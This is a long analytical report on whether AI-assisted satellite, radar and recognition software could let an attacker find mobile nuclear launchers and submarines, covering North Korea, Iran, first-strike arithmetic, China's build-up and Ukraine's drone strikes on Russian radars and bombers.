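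Having to search the full circle is the worst case for the attacker. Steep or soft ground may keep a heavy launcher on the roads. If there is only one road, after 45 minutes the launcher is somewhere on a 60-kilometre stretch of it. Each junction adds more road to search. Bends help the attacker, because a launcher that drives 30 kilometres on a mountain road may end up only 15 kilometres from where it started.

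An attacker also needs fewer weapons if a launcher stays on a road. Suppose that one nuclear explosion destroys any launcher within 5 kilometres. Six explosions would cover the 60-kilometre stretch of road. Covering the full circle would take at least 36, and more in practice because round blast areas leave gaps unless they overlap. Fetter and Sankaran similarly estimate that an attacker would need several to a dozen warheads for a launcher confined to one road, and at least several dozen if it can use other roads or leave them. At 36 warheads per launcher, destroying a hundred launchers would take 3,600, close to the total that all nuclear-armed states have deployed.

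Continuous tracking would keep the circle of possible launcher locations small only until the attacker fires, because the launcher can still move during the weapon's flight. A fresh sighting is therefore much more useful for a weapon that is already nearby than for a distant ballistic missile.

Tracking reduces false alarms by shrinking the area to search. Suppose there is one other lorry per square kilometre and the software mistakes 0.1% of them for launchers, as in the report's opening example. A search 45 minutes after the last sighting covers 2,800 lorries and produces about three false alarms for the one launcher. A search after five minutes covers 35 lorries and will probably produce none. But the tracker must match every new sighting to the same vehicle. If the launcher enters a tunnel with two similar lorries and all three leave by different exits, the attacker has to follow all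 of them or guess which one is the launcher.

### What recognition software has achieved

Software that searches satellite pictures usually cuts them into small squares and scores each one by how closely it resembles the examples the software learned from. It then groups neighbouring high-scoring squares into candidate locations for a person to check. One of the best-documented searches for missiles looked for fixed air-defence sites on China's south-eastern coast. *Broad Area Search and Detection of Surface-to-Air Missile Sites Using Spatial Fusion*, a follow-up study from 2020, summarises that search, by Marcum and colleagues. Their software cut the area to be examined from about 90,000 square kilometres, roughly the size of Portugal, to 135. People then checked about 2,100 candidate locations in an average of 42 minutes. That was 81 times faster than searching by eye, which implies about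 57 hours without the software.

The area contained 16 known sites, including two that the search discovered. Fewer than one in a hundred candidates could therefore have been a real site. People had to reject all the others, which was feasible because each check took only about a second.

The 2020 study trained a new detector on 101 Chinese sites, all outside the search area, so the detector could not succeed by memorizing the sites there. It also used images with half-metre resolution to train detectors for parts of a site, such as launch pads and groups of launchers. Combining the parts makes sense because a candidate with several launch pads and launchers in the right arrangement is more convincing than a single suspicious rectangle.

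Air-defence sites of this kind suit image recognition unusually well. The main detector examined squares about 300 metres wide, large enough to contain a whole pattern of pads and tracks, and the pattern doesn't move, so a month-old picture of it is still useful. A launcher under trees has no such pattern around it, and during a 42-minute check it could drive 28 kilometres and end up anywhere within about 2,500 square kilometres.

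A recognition program can fail when the sensor's view changes. According to Fetter and Sankaran, the American air force trained one on data from a sensor that viewed a single surface-to-surface missile at an angle, then tested it on data from a sensor that viewed several missiles from almost directly overhead. The program was right about 25% of the time but estimated its success rate at 90%. A commander who relied on that estimate would expect nine out of ten strikes to hit when only two or three would.

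That result became public in 2021, and image recognition has improved greatly since then, so 25% is a poor guide to what the best current models would score. The false confidence is the more lasting problem, because in a war the enemy would deliberately change how its launchers look and behave, and nobody could measure the program's new error rate until the strikes had succeeded or failed.

A shortage of training images adds to the difficulty. Rafael Loss and Joseph Johnson argued that there were too few pictures of nuclear launchers to train a reliable system. In *AI Risks to Nuclear Deterrence Are Real*, Kallenborn (2019) granted that the limits were real but replied that AI would not work alone. Intelligence agencies can collect secret images for training, analysts can check a find against other pictures, and knowledge of an enemy's routines can narrow the search. This is a good answer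 for launchers in or near their garrisons but a weaker one for launchers on the move because, as Kallenborn admits, the checking takes extra time.

### North Korea's roads

Lieber and Press (2017), two American political scientists, made the best-known estimate of how well sensors could find mobile missiles. They imagined a war in which the United States and its allies tried to destroy a small force of North Korean nuclear launchers. They assumed the launchers would stay in hardened shelters in peacetime and that some would drive out during the war. They used a digital map of North Korea's roads and terrain to calculate which stretches of road would be visible to radar from different positions.

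| Sensors | Share of roads in view |
|---|---|
| Radar satellite, average usable pass | 90% |
| Four drones circling 80 km outside the country | 54% |
| Four stealthy drones inside the country | 84% |
| Both groups of drones together | 97% |

The satellites are overhead only intermittently. Lieber and Press calculated that each makes about 2.5 usable passes a day, and that if the United States and its main allies shared their military radar satellites, the gaps between passes could be as short as 24 minutes. A launcher crew that knew the orbits could drive from one shelter to another in that time, though with little margin for error. If the crew kept driving at 40 kilometres an hour, it could be 16 kilometres away by the next pass.

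Drones outside the border can watch continuously, but mountains and distance hide almost half of the roads from them. Drones inside the country wait for another sensor to report a suspicious vehicle. Using sensors with a range of 50 kilometres, they could reach and inspect 84% of the roads within five minutes.

None of these figures is a detection rate. The radar may miss a launcher on a visible road, or the software may mistake it for a fuel tanker. As a hypothetical example, if the sensors detected 90% of the launchers on visible roads and analysts correctly identified 90% of those, the chance of finding any one launcher would fall from 97% to about 79%. The calculation also leaves out launchers that never use a road during the war and assumes that the stealthy drones survive North Korea's air defences.

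North Korea is also an unusually favourable case for the attacker. Reviewing the article in *Article Review 88*, Ludvik (2017) warned that readers could overestimate how vulnerable mobile launchers are. He noted that Lieber and Press say in a footnote that their results do not carry over directly to much larger countries such as Russia and China. China has about 80 times North Korea's area, and an aircraft off its coast would be of little use for observing areas thousands of kilometres inland.

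Even North Korea now has a large force of mobile launchers. 38 North's *Is North Korea Pursuing a “Juche-Oriented” Nuclear Triad?* (2026) reports that the country has more than 200 launchers for short- and medium-range missiles that can carry nuclear or conventional warheads, and that it is preparing to build many more. A picture of a launcher does not show which warhead is on the missile, so an attacker looking only for nuclear-armed launchers might have to hunt all of them.

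### Ways to stay hidden

A launcher crew can hide under netting or trees, move between satellite passes, and use landlines instead of radio. Its army can jam radars, put out decoys and dig tunnels. Tunnels are especially useful because they interrupt tracking. The attacker cannot tell whether a launcher is still inside, and has to watch every exit until it comes out.

Disguising real launchers as ordinary vehicles may work even better than building hundreds of decoys. Fetter and Sankaran describe a Soviet project of the 1980s to put an intercontinental missile in a vehicle that looked exactly like a common articulated lorry and weighed about the same as a loaded one. Because there was no visible difference, neither the sharpest satellite camera nor better image recognition could have picked it out among the hundreds of thousands of similar lorries on Soviet roads.

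A state can also try to fool the recognition software by altering what the sensors see. Researchers have made small changes to stop signs that cause a self-driving car's software to misread them. Changes designed to fool one model often fool others, so a defender would not need a copy of the enemy's program. In 2020 another team broke 13 recently proposed methods of protecting software against such changes. However, a paint pattern that fools a camera will do little to a radar, and the defender cannot test it against the enemy's full set of sensors before a war.

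The attacker would also have trouble testing its system. Fetter and Sankaran point out that a state may never show its full set of countermeasures in peacetime exercises. In the first Gulf War, for example, the Patriot missile-defence system failed at first because Iraqi missiles broke up as they came down, and the debris disrupted its tracking software. Engineers had time to make the eleven software changes it needed during a conventional war, but an attacker trying to destroy nuclear launchers in one blow would not have time for such fixes.

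Shooting down or blinding satellites is a more drastic response. It would work best against a few expensive radar satellites and much less well against hundreds of cheap ones that the owner can replace quickly.

Lieber and Press expected these contests between hiders and hunters to favour the hunters, who are usually richer and can use many kinds of sensors. They also argued that hiding a force in one way often exposes it in another. Launchers that avoid the coast to escape offshore drones are crowded into a smaller area inland. Crews that stay off the radio are harder to locate but easier to cut off from their commanders. Extra guards around a site suggest that it contains something valuable.

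Fetter and Sankaran disagree with Lieber and Press. They think a capable opponent should be able to defeat persistent tracking, but doubt that it would trust its countermeasures enough to do without more missiles. The two views are partly about different countries. North Korea is small and poor and has little traffic for launchers to hide in, while Russia and China have space, money and millions of lorries. The two pairs still disagree about the years ahead, because Lieber and Press expected sensors to keep improving faster than ways to avoid them.

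The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *The Hunt for Mobile Missiles* supports part of their case. It argues that the danger to launchers comes from combining drone video, phone tracking, hacked computers, satellites and human agents, not from a breakthrough in any single sensor. On this account, AI would mainly direct the collection of this intelligence and extract targets from it. Disguising a launcher as a lorry gives no protection if somebody in the garrison has already passed on its number plate. But the institute also considers additional nuclear missiles the most likely countermeasure, and expects states to use AI to generate false pictures and messages about where their missiles are.

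### From the Scud hunt to Iran

Armed forces have hunted mobile launchers in wartime, though only ones with conventional missiles. In 1991 the American-led coalition's aircraft could attack almost anywhere in Iraq, but their crews rarely knew where to look for Iraq's mobile Scud launchers. Satellites could detect the heat of a launch, but the launcher could have driven off by the time an aircraft arrived.

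Israel hunted Iranian launchers in June 2025, and American and Israeli forces did so together in 2026. By then they had better radar satellites than the coalition of 1991, and drones that could stay over an area and watch it. The Korea Economic Institute's *Tactical and Operational Lessons North Korea Is Learning From the Iran War* still concludes that Iran's mobile launchers and underground depots were too widely dispersed for the attackers to destroy them all. Iran kept striking back, and the institute expects this to encourage North Korea to dig deeper depots and hide their entrances better.

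AI's contribution is much less clear. Scharre and Depp (2026), who study military AI, say that the Pentagon used it in Iran to support intelligence analysis and planning. That could include sorting pictures of possible launchers, but they do not describe such a task. The New Republic's *The AI Ghost in the Nuclear War Machine* credits AI-powered intelligence with the precision of the American and Israeli attacks, including those that killed Iran's supreme leader and many of its commanders. But spies, intercepted calls and years of patient surveillance could produce the same results, and the outcome of a strike does not show which method located the target.

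Much of any improvement in destroying launchers could also come from control of the air. Whether a person or a program spots the launcher, an armed drone already overhead can fire within minutes, keeping the area of uncertainty near 35 square kilometres or less. The drone can also watch a tunnel entrance for days. This would be far harder over Russia or China, whose air defences are much stronger.

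The Iranian campaigns therefore show that a well-equipped attacker can hunt launchers for weeks and still leave a significant number of them. But they are an imperfect test of a nuclear hunt, because an attacker in a conventional war can wait until firing reveals a launcher's position, then try to destroy it before it fires again. An attacker hunting nuclear missiles would need to destroy the launchers before they first fired.

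### Left of launch

American planners call attempts to stop a missile before it takes off "left of launch", because preparations appear to the left of the launch on a timeline and interception in flight appears to the right. The New Republic traces the term's first public use to a 2014 memo between the heads of the army and navy, who wanted a cheaper and more sustainable approach than relying on interceptors. The term now covers cyberattacks, sabotage, and air or missile strikes on launchers and missile factories. The magazine says such methods proved effective against North Korean missile tests under President Obama, though outsiders can rarely tell sabotage from an ordinary engineering failure.

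To strike in time, the attacker must know that a launch is coming. Fetter and Sankaran cite an American military research programme that trains algorithms to search satellite images and other data for signs that North Korea or another adversary is preparing to launch a missile. Solid fuel leaves less time to find these signs. The Heritage Foundation's *North Korea* explains that a solid-fuelled missile is exposed for less time before launch and does not need fuel lorries, which satellites could spot. With less warning, an attacker could feel pressure to act earlier and on weaker evidence.

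Rhombus Power, a private company, offers one of the few public figures for the accuracy of AI predictions in this field. According to The New Republic, it has a $200 million air force contract and reportedly tracks North Korean missile launches for an unnamed government client. Its Ambient system made about 32,000 predictions in 2023, of which about 25,000, or 78%, were accurate. The magazine doubts that this is good enough for starting a nuclear conflict, but the overall rate is weak evidence either way, because a system can score 78% by getting thousands of easy predictions right. The relevant measure is how often it would declare a launch imminent when none was planned, because acting on that error would mean attacking a nuclear-armed state that had not been about to fire.

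Better analysis can also prevent an attack. Rhombus officials say that during a flare-up between India and Pakistan, their system identified activity at Pakistani bases that could have been mistaken for nuclear preparations. No one outside the company has confirmed this, but the same software could plausibly be used this way.

Stopping an imminent launch requires much the same satellites, malware and missiles as a disarming first strike, which is a problem for a nuclear-armed opponent. A commentary in the South China Morning Post describes "left of launch", or attacking missiles before they are launched, as a euphemism for old-fashioned counterforce. It warns that the approach will unsettle North Korea, a new nuclear power that already feels vulnerable. When a Trump administration review made such attacks part of missile defence, Laura Grego of the Union of Concerned Scientists objected that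 this amounted to a first-strike capability, whatever the United States called it.

North Korea could respond by moving its launchers out of their shelters early in a crisis, which American analysts might see as preparation for an attack. The Foreign Policy Research Institute wrote in 2020 that no country had ever fully dispersed its mobile missiles, and that doing so could provoke the very strike it was meant to avoid. A government might also send out a few launchers to show resolve, and want the enemy to see them. Software trained on peacetime exercises would have no example of a full dispersal to learn from, so it would have no good basis for judging whether a government was afraid, was bluffing, or had decided to fire.

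A government that finds foreign malware in its missile network may not be able to tell whether the malware is meant to spy or to block a launch order. Even if it finds none, it cannot be sure the network is clean. It might then give local commanders more freedom to fire without an order from the capital, which would make the missiles harder to disable remotely but also easier to launch by mistake.

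## Whether better detection makes a disarming first strike possible

Finding one submarine or launcher does little for an attacker who fears retaliation from the rest. Since the cold war the United States and Russia have lived with mutual assured destruction (MAD), in which each could devastate the other even after suffering a first strike. Glaser (2025), in *The End of MAD?*, calls MAD a condition rather than a strategy, because he thinks two rich rivals would end up in it however hard they tried to escape. He estimates that tens or low hundreds of nuclear weapons could do catastrophic damage and perhaps destroy a society. The United States and Russia each have roughly 1,700 deployed warheads, so either would still have about 85 after an attack that destroyed 95% of them.

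### What an attacker must do at once

*An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) argues that AI could let one country escape mutually assured destruction by the mid-2030s. It lists the requirements for a disarming strike and how AI might help meet them.

| Task | Main obstacle | How AI might help, according to Pimpale |
|---|---|---|
| Prevent launch on warning | Silo missiles can leave before the warheads land | Cyberattacks that delay or cast doubt on the warning |
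| Destroy submarines | Nobody knows where they are | Cheaper radar and lidar satellites, better underwater drones |
| Destroy mobile launchers | They move and hide | The same radar satellites |
| Destroy silos | Each needs almost a direct hit | More accurate missiles |
| Intercept surviving missiles | Interceptors cost more than missiles | Tens of thousands of cheap interceptors in orbit |

The attacker's leaders must also overcome their own deep reluctance to use nuclear weapons, known as the nuclear taboo. Pimpale thinks accurate missiles with very small warheads could cut deaths in the target country from millions to tens of thousands, which he considers within the range governments are willing to accept when they start a war.

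An attacker could also try to prevent retaliation by disabling the command system. Winter-Levy and Lalwani (2025), in *Could AI Change Nuclear Deterrence*, think AI-assisted hacking might help, but they doubt that it could disable a whole system at once. Some command bunkers are 700 metres down in solid rock. Retaliation may not require a living leader either. In an interview with the careers charity 80,000 Hours, Lalwani pointed out that British submarines carry a sealed letter from the prime minister, which the captain opens after concluding that an attack has destroyed the country. During the cold war, the Soviet Union built Perimeter, a system meant to trigger retaliation automatically if the leadership was dead.

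All of this has to happen within minutes, because the first explosion warns everyone who is still able to fire.

### The arithmetic of ten submarines

Suppose a country has ten missile submarines at sea and an attacker destroys each one with probability *p*, independently of the others. The chance of destroying all ten is *p*¹⁰.

| Chance of destroying each submarine | Chance of destroying all ten | Average number of survivors |
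|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% | 5 |
| 90% | 35% | 1 |
| 99% | 90% | 0.1 |
| 99.9% | 99% | 0.01 |

Even a navy with a 90% chance of destroying any given submarine would leave at least one survivor in about two out of three attempts to destroy them all. Stefanick does not expect any navy to come close to that success rate in the next 20 years.

One surviving submarine may be enough to make the attack a disaster for the attacker. Winter-Levy told 80,000 Hours that a single submarine could carry as many as 200 warheads, though the usual load is smaller. *Would US and Russian nuclear forces survive a first strike?* puts the number of American warheads at sea in 2018 at about 945, or about 68 for each of the navy's 14 missile submarines. Both 68 and 200 warheads fall within Glaser's range for catastrophic damage.

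The table assumes that each submarine's fate is independent of the others'. A single breakthrough in detection would make that assumption false. Suppose a new sensor had a 90% chance of exposing every submarine and a 10% chance of exposing none. Each submarine would still have a 90% chance of being lost, but the chance of losing all ten would rise from 35% to 90%. Building more submarines of the same kind would not help. Theft of the fleet's patrol plans would also expose every submarine at once.

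The shared cause also means that the attacker can fail completely. There is a one in ten chance that the sensor doesn't work and all ten submarines survive. If the odds for each submarine were independent, the chance of all ten surviving would be one in ten billion. The attacker would have to decide whether to trust the sensor without having tried it against a whole fleet in wartime.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a game-theory paper mainly about the race to build advanced AI, offers a formula for how good the odds must be. If π is the chance that the strike disarms the enemy, *V* the gain from success and *D* the loss from retaliation, and one leaves out any fixed cost of acting, striking beats a lasting peace only when

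$$V > \frac{1-\pi}{\pi}\,D$$

If a first strike has a 35% chance of success, the gain from success must be nearly twice the loss from failure for the expected gain to outweigh the expected loss. At 90%, the gain need only be a ninth of the loss, but if failure means losing dozens of cities, a ninth of that loss still outweighs most political gains.

### The case that AI could end MAD

Pimpale argues mainly from cost. He thinks the obstacles he lists have held because overcoming them all was too expensive, not physically impossible. If a missile costs $1 million and an interceptor $10 million, the defender can add missiles for less than an attacker spends to stop them. AI could reverse this by doing most of the design, testing paperwork and management that make aerospace equipment expensive. If interceptors cost $100,000, the attacker could outbuild the defender.

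That example requires the price of interceptors to fall a hundredfold, but Pimpale's general forecast is a tenfold fall. A tenfold fall would bring the interceptor to $1 million, the same price as the missile, and an attacker usually needs more than one interceptor for each warhead.

Even the tenfold fall in prices looks difficult on Pimpale's own evidence. At two rocket companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace, research and development takes 28–48% of spending, and administration and sales take 21–22%. If AI made all of this work free, 31–51% of the original cost would remain, so prices would fall by a factor of two or three. To reach ten, the companies would also have to cut the remaining costs, which include materials, technicians and launch operations, by roughly two-thirds to four-fifths. Pimpale replies that the price of purchased parts includes a lot of hidden research cost. A star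 tracker, which tells a satellite which way it is pointing, can cost over $100,000 although its components may be worth only a few thousand. Making thousands of star trackers would also lower their price, even without AI.

Pimpale's argument requires a larger improvement in missile defence than in anything else. In *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, a longer version of the argument, he writes that the United States has only 44 interceptors, each with a 55% chance of success. Firing four at each warhead would raise the chance of stopping it to 96% if the shots were independent, but 11 warheads would then use up the whole stock, with a 63% chance of stopping all 11. Even a system that stopped each warhead with 99% probability would have only a 13% chance of stopping all 200 from one submarine. Pimpale therefore imagines about 100,000 interceptors in orbit and thousands more on the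 ground.

Pimpale's argument is more persuasive on timing. He thinks a strike would be most feasible "out of the blue", in peacetime, when most of the enemy's launchers, bombers and submarines are still at their bases. The attacker would then avoid most of the difficulty of tracking moving launchers and would have to find only a handful of submarines at sea. With three at sea and a 90% chance of destroying each, the chance of destroying all three is 73%, compared with 35% for ten. Missiles from submarines near the enemy's coast could arrive in under 10 minutes, while he estimates that leaders would need at least 15 to assess the attack and order a response.

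### The case that MAD will last

Glaser concludes that American prospects of limiting the damage from a major nuclear war are "poor and declining". He bases this on a set of articles, including Stefanick's on submarines and Fetter and Sankaran's on new sensors, so his conclusion summarizes their evidence more than it adds to it. It also rests on an older economic argument, which *Variable MADness* attributes to him, that modest spending on retaliatory forces can offset very large spending on ways to destroy them. Pimpale accepts that this has been true so far but predicts that AI will reverse it.

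Winter-Levy and Lalwani put more weight on the defender's ability to take countermeasures. The defender can use nets, decoys and faster launchers without having AI as good as the attacker's, and the attacker has to overcome all of them to be sure of success.

They also doubt that a leader would trust a system that nobody could rehearse against the enemy's real forces without appearing to start a war. Lalwani asked listeners of 80,000 Hours to imagine telling the president that an AI system had located all of China's nuclear weapons with complete certainty. The president would have to believe this and then be willing to launch hundreds or thousands of nuclear weapons based on it.

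History gives this some support. The United States had nuclear weapons for four years before the Soviet Union did and never used them to disarm it. Pimpale describes a secret 1983 American study that found that, under generous assumptions, the new MX missile might destroy all 1,398 Soviet silos. The US Navy was also tracking most Soviet missile submarines at the time, but no president acted on these advantages.

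A government may not need to be certain of destroying every enemy weapon before it strikes first, though. One school of American strategists, which has long had the government's support, favours "damage limitation", which means destroying as many enemy weapons as possible even if some will survive. Winter-Levy, who describes the debate without taking this side, says its supporters see a huge difference between losing two cities and losing 20. A government that thought this way might never attack out of the blue, but it could find a 90% effective strike attractive if it believed a nuclear war was about to start anyway.

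### How fast each side can adapt

Both camps accept that countermeasures exist but disagree over whether the defender could deploy them in time. Winter-Levy describes this as a race between how fast AI progress turns into military advantage and how fast threatened states adapt. Pimpale expects the attacker to win because its AI would design a way around each countermeasure faster than the defender could produce new countermeasures. He estimates that a country with a large enough lead in AI would need two to five years to become able to attack.

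Navies cannot replace their submarines on that timetable. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) gives the example of America's new Columbia class. Construction of the first boat began in 2020 and should end in 2031, and the navy plans to keep the class in service until late in the century. A rival that took five years to develop a way to find these submarines would finish long before the United States could design a replacement. But the navy could send more of its existing submarines to sea much sooner, and Pimpale himself thinks defenders could build tunnels and decoys for mobile launchers relatively quickly.

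The attacker has to build things as well. Pimpale acknowledges that even an infinitely capable AI would eventually have to wait for people to run experiments. If design took up 60% of a ten-year weapons programme and AI made it instantaneous, the programme would still take four years. Some of the remaining work would be hard to hide, since every government with radar would notice a launch campaign for 100,000 interceptors. Pimpale suggests disguising orbital weapons, for example as data centres in space. This might work for a few bombs, but it would be much harder with a whole missile shield, and one spy could expose the disguise.

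Winter-Levy is more worried about software. A country might suddenly become much better at analysing the satellite pictures, intercepted signals and sonar recordings it already collects. Its rivals would see nothing change, so they would have no reason to build countermeasures. This is the most plausible way for their forces to become dangerously vulnerable for a time. However, it would improve the attacker's targeting without providing the missile shield, which Pimpale says makes the plan viable.

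Gradual progress in AI therefore favours the defender, if its government pays attention and spends money. A sudden jump would be much more dangerous. Winter-Levy and Lalwani accept that their argument weakens if AI systems go from human level to far beyond it in weeks or months, although they expect armed forces to need much longer to test new methods and rewrite their plans.

### What fear alone can do

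A state that believes its forces are exposed will act much the same whether or not it is right. Lieber and Press argue that even countries with secure arsenals have good reason to compete hard, because weapons that can survive today may become vulnerable later. Detection software makes this worse because rivals cannot see it. A country cannot prove that it has no secret method of finding submarines, and revealing how its system works would show the other side how to evade it.

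Governments can protect themselves in several ways, most of which make an accident or a mistaken launch more likely. Winter-Levy and Lalwani expect a worried state to build more warheads and put more of them on mobile launchers. It might also delegate launch authority to crews or require fewer steps before a counterattack. Pimpale, who disagrees with them about the technology, also expects larger arsenals, shorter decision times and more reliance on launch on warning. He thinks these reactions could begin before anyone had finished building the new weapons.

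Sending bombers away from their bases early in a crisis could be misread as easily as moving launchers out of their shelters. Kallenborn thinks the mere possibility of a brief window for a successful strike is destabilising, because neither side would know whether the window was open.

The pressure to fire first can be put in numbers. Suppose a leader thinks the enemy will attack with probability *q*, and that either an enemy attack or a failed first strike of his own would bring the same loss *D*. Waiting has an expected loss of *qD*, and striking first has one of (1 − π)*D*. Even if victory brought no gain at all, striking first would look better when

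$$q > 1 - \pi$$

A leader who thinks his strike has a 35% chance of success would have to be at least 65% sure that an attack was coming before he struck. If an AI system persuades him, rightly or wrongly, that the chance is 90%, he needs to be only 10% sure. An enemy that suspects he trusts the system has more reason to fear him, and so will think an attack more likely. Real leaders don't decide by a formula, and many would refuse to kill millions of people on a guess. But Glaser describes a similar Cold War finding, that all-out nuclear war was most likely to start because one side believed the other was about to attack and tried to protect itself.

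Horowitz (2026), in an essay on AI and strategic stability, argues that states confident in their second-strike forces are less likely to adopt AI in ways that speed up escalation. *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (2019) makes a similar point about the cold war, when the threat of mutual destruction eventually led both superpowers to reduce the role of pre-emption in their war plans. If leaders lost confidence in their second-strike forces, they might expand that role again.

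A frightened state might also attack its rival's AI. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, expect states to disable a rival's AI projects before the rival gains a decisive advantage. Pimpale lists sabotaging supply chains, poisoning training data and striking data centres among the defender's options, and warns that striking data centres would probably start a war.

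### China's build-up

China has greatly enlarged its nuclear arsenal in recent years, and fear of a disarming strike may be one reason. Carnegie Endowment's *Tides of Change* (2018) reports that some Western scholars thought the United States might be able to destroy all of China's nuclear forces in a first strike, and that some Chinese strategists shared this fear. Earlier technical work had already given grounds for it. *Survivability of China's Sea-Based Nuclear Forces* (Wu, 2011) judged China's Jin-class missile submarines vulnerable even in shallow water. Wu also calculated that missiles fired from Chinese coastal waters would have to get past three layers of American interceptors.

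These worries predate most of the current interest in AI and come partly from missile defence. So AI could have strengthened China's motive to build more weapons, but cannot have created that motive.

A country's choice of weapons doesn't prove that it expects its mobile launchers to become easier to find. In 2021, researchers studying commercial satellite pictures found three large fields of new missile silos in northern China. China may have built them because it expected satellites to get better at finding its mobile launchers, since silos don't depend on hiding. It may also have wanted to launch faster, match the superpowers, or discourage American intervention in a war over Taiwan. China publishes too little about its nuclear planning for outsiders to say how much each motive contributed.

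The Carnegie Endowment study warned that better American submarine hunting might put pressure on China's promise never to use nuclear weapons first, and that dropping the promise could lead the United States and its allies to hunt Chinese submarines even harder. CNAS's *Averting AI Armageddon* (2025) describes a shift from a nuclear order led by two powers to a more volatile one led by three. In such an order, weapons that China builds to survive an American strike may also alarm Russia or India.

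### Large and small arsenals

Two imagined arsenals show how much size and variety matter. In both, the attacker destroys each target with an independent probability of 99%.

| Arsenal | Targets | Chance of destroying everything |
|---|---|---|
| 10 submarines, 100 mobile launchers, 300 silos | 410 | 1.6% |
| 2 submarines, 50 mobile launchers | 52 | 59% |

Having several kinds of nuclear forces protects the large arsenal from a single breakthrough in detection. If a new sensor made the loss of all ten submarines certain, the chance of destroying everything would rise only from 1.6% to 1.8%, because the attacker would still have to destroy the launchers and silos. Real arsenals are less evenly balanced. The United States keeps a much larger share of its warheads on submarines than Russia or China does and has no mobile launchers for its long-range missiles, so it would be hurt the most of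 the three if submarines became easy to find. Britain's only nuclear forces are its submarines, so it would have nothing to fall back on.

A small arsenal is also vulnerable because an attacker may be able to intercept the missiles that survive a first strike. Lalwani thinks American defences would probably stop a lone long-range missile but would do far worse against a barrage. According to Winter-Levy, the United States is discussing a system that could cost around $3.5 trillion over 20 years and might block North Korea's long-range missiles, though not Russia's. If North Korea believes the system will work, it has a reason to build more missiles or find ways around it, such as underwater drones.

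Some small nuclear powers also have less capable enemies. Pimpale thinks only the United States and China could attempt the kind of strike he describes. Pakistan's most likely attacker is India, which has neither a comparable AI industry nor America's fleet of satellites. India in turn has to consider China, which has both AI and a growing number of sensors. If a less advanced attacker had a 90% chance of destroying each target instead of 99%, its chance of destroying all of even the small arsenal in the table would fall to 0.4%.

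A small state can deter an attack if the attacker doubts it can destroy every warhead. The state doesn't need to guarantee that dozens would survive. North Korea deters the United States and South Korea this way, although their combined economy is about a thousand times larger than its own. Decoys and tunnels can increase the attacker's doubt fairly safely, but they take time and money. Delegating launch authority is quicker and costs almost nothing. Winter-Levy and Lalwani worry most about such shortcuts in countries like India and Pakistan, which have fewer resources and less experience managing nuclear weapons than the superpowers.

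## Ukraine's drone attacks on Russian bombers and warning radars

Ukraine, which has no nuclear weapons, has attacked parts of Russia's nuclear force with drones. In May 2024 it struck two early-warning radar sites. In June 2025 it destroyed bombers at several air bases, including one base more than 4,000 kilometres from Ukraine. Ukraine gave conventional military reasons for both attacks, but a nuclear-armed enemy planning a counterforce attack would want to destroy the same targets. Russia's reactions are therefore rare evidence of how a nuclear-armed state behaves when it starts to lose such bombers and radars.

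### The radars at Armavir and Orsk

Armavir, in southern Russia, has two Voronezh-DM radars, which RFE/RL says have a range of about 6,000 kilometres. A drone attack damaged the site on 22 or 23 May 2024 (accounts differ on the day). Bloomberg's *Ukraine Says It Struck Anti-Missile Defense Radar in Russia* (2024) cites a Ukrainian intelligence source who attributed the attack to the country's military intelligence. According to The War Zone's *Strike On Russian Strategic Early Warning Radar Site Is A Big Deal* (2024), a satellite image shows debris around one radar building, and photographs from the ground show severe damage to both.

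A few days later drones reached Orsk, near Kazakhstan and about 1,500 kilometres from Ukrainian-held territory. A satellite picture showed dark spots on the Voronezh-M radar there, probably from a fire, but UNN, a Ukrainian news agency, reports that the picture was too coarse to show how bad the damage was. *Ukraine Strikes Russian Early-Warning Radars* (Liang, 2024) mentions no use of AI in either attack. A radar building doesn't move, so a drone needs little more than its coordinates to hit it.

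Unnamed Ukrainian officials said that the radars watched Ukrainian forces in the south and tracked drones and missiles. James Acton, whose work on entanglement came up earlier, doubted this because of the curvature of the earth. At distance *d*, a radar near the ground cannot see anything below a height of roughly

$$h = \frac{d^2}{2R}$$

Here *R* is about 8,500 kilometres, a third more than the earth's true radius, because the air bends radio waves slightly downwards. At 500 kilometres, roughly the distance from Armavir to central Crimea, *h* is about 15 kilometres. Drones fly far below that height, but a ballistic missile can climb above it.

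Acton therefore thought that the Armavir radar might help against ballistic missiles aimed at Crimea and a narrow area around it, but would detect drones and aircraft only in unlikely circumstances. Ukraine had started firing such missiles, supplied by the United States, a month earlier. The attack on Orsk is harder to explain this way, since the radar there faces south over Kazakhstan towards the Middle East and western China.

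Damage to a radar makes Russia's warning less reliable, even though it destroys no missiles. The War Zone notes that gaps in overlapping coverage could make it harder to rule out a false alarm. Officers who receive a mistaken satellite warning might then have no working radar to check it against. The United States told Ukraine it was concerned about the strikes, and an American official said the two sites had not supported Russia's war.

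### Operation Spider's Web

The Security Service of Ukraine (SBU) attacked the bomber bases on 1 June 2025, after about 18 months of preparation. Its head, Vasyl Maliuk, described the method in the SBU's *‘Spider Web’ is the result of a unique symbiosis*. Ukrainian agents set up a haulage company in the Russian city of Chelyabinsk, near an office of Russia's security service. They bought five lorries and hired drivers, who carried ordinary cargo to make the company look genuine.

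The lorries later carried wooden cabins with drones hidden inside. Batteries and solar panels kept the drones charged. The Russian drivers, who did not know what they were carrying, parked near the bases, and the SBU opened the cabin roofs by remote control. The SBU had smuggled 150 drones into Russia, and 117 of them took off. The lorries then blew up. The agents had left the country by then.

Each drone carried 1.6 kilograms of explosive and cost $600–1,000, according to CSIS's *How Ukraine’s Operation “Spider’s Web” Redefines Asymmetric Warfare*, by Kateryna Bondar. The drones struck four bases: Belaya in Siberia, Olenya in the Arctic, and Ivanovo and Dyagilevo nearer Moscow. Russia also reported an attack in the Amur region, in the far east, but nobody has confirmed any damage there. Russian air defences had no time to react because the drones took off just outside the airfields.

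Estimates of the damage vary widely. The Security Service of Ukraine (SBU) claims to have hit 41 aircraft, most of them beyond repair, and puts the loss at over $7 billion (*SSU releases unique footage of special operation 'Spider Web'*). American officials thought the drones had hit up to 20 aircraft and destroyed about ten (Reuters, *Exclusive-Ukraine hit fewer Russian planes than it estimated, US officials say*, 2025). Liang (2025), in *Russian Strategic Forces Suffer Twin Setbacks*, puts the likely toll at seven Tu-95MS bombers, four Tu-22M3 bombers and one cargo plane. Analysts at the defence publisher Janes counted at least 22 aircraft as destroyed or heavily damaged. Much of the disagreement may come from the difference between hitting an aircraft and destroying it, but no outside count is close to 41.

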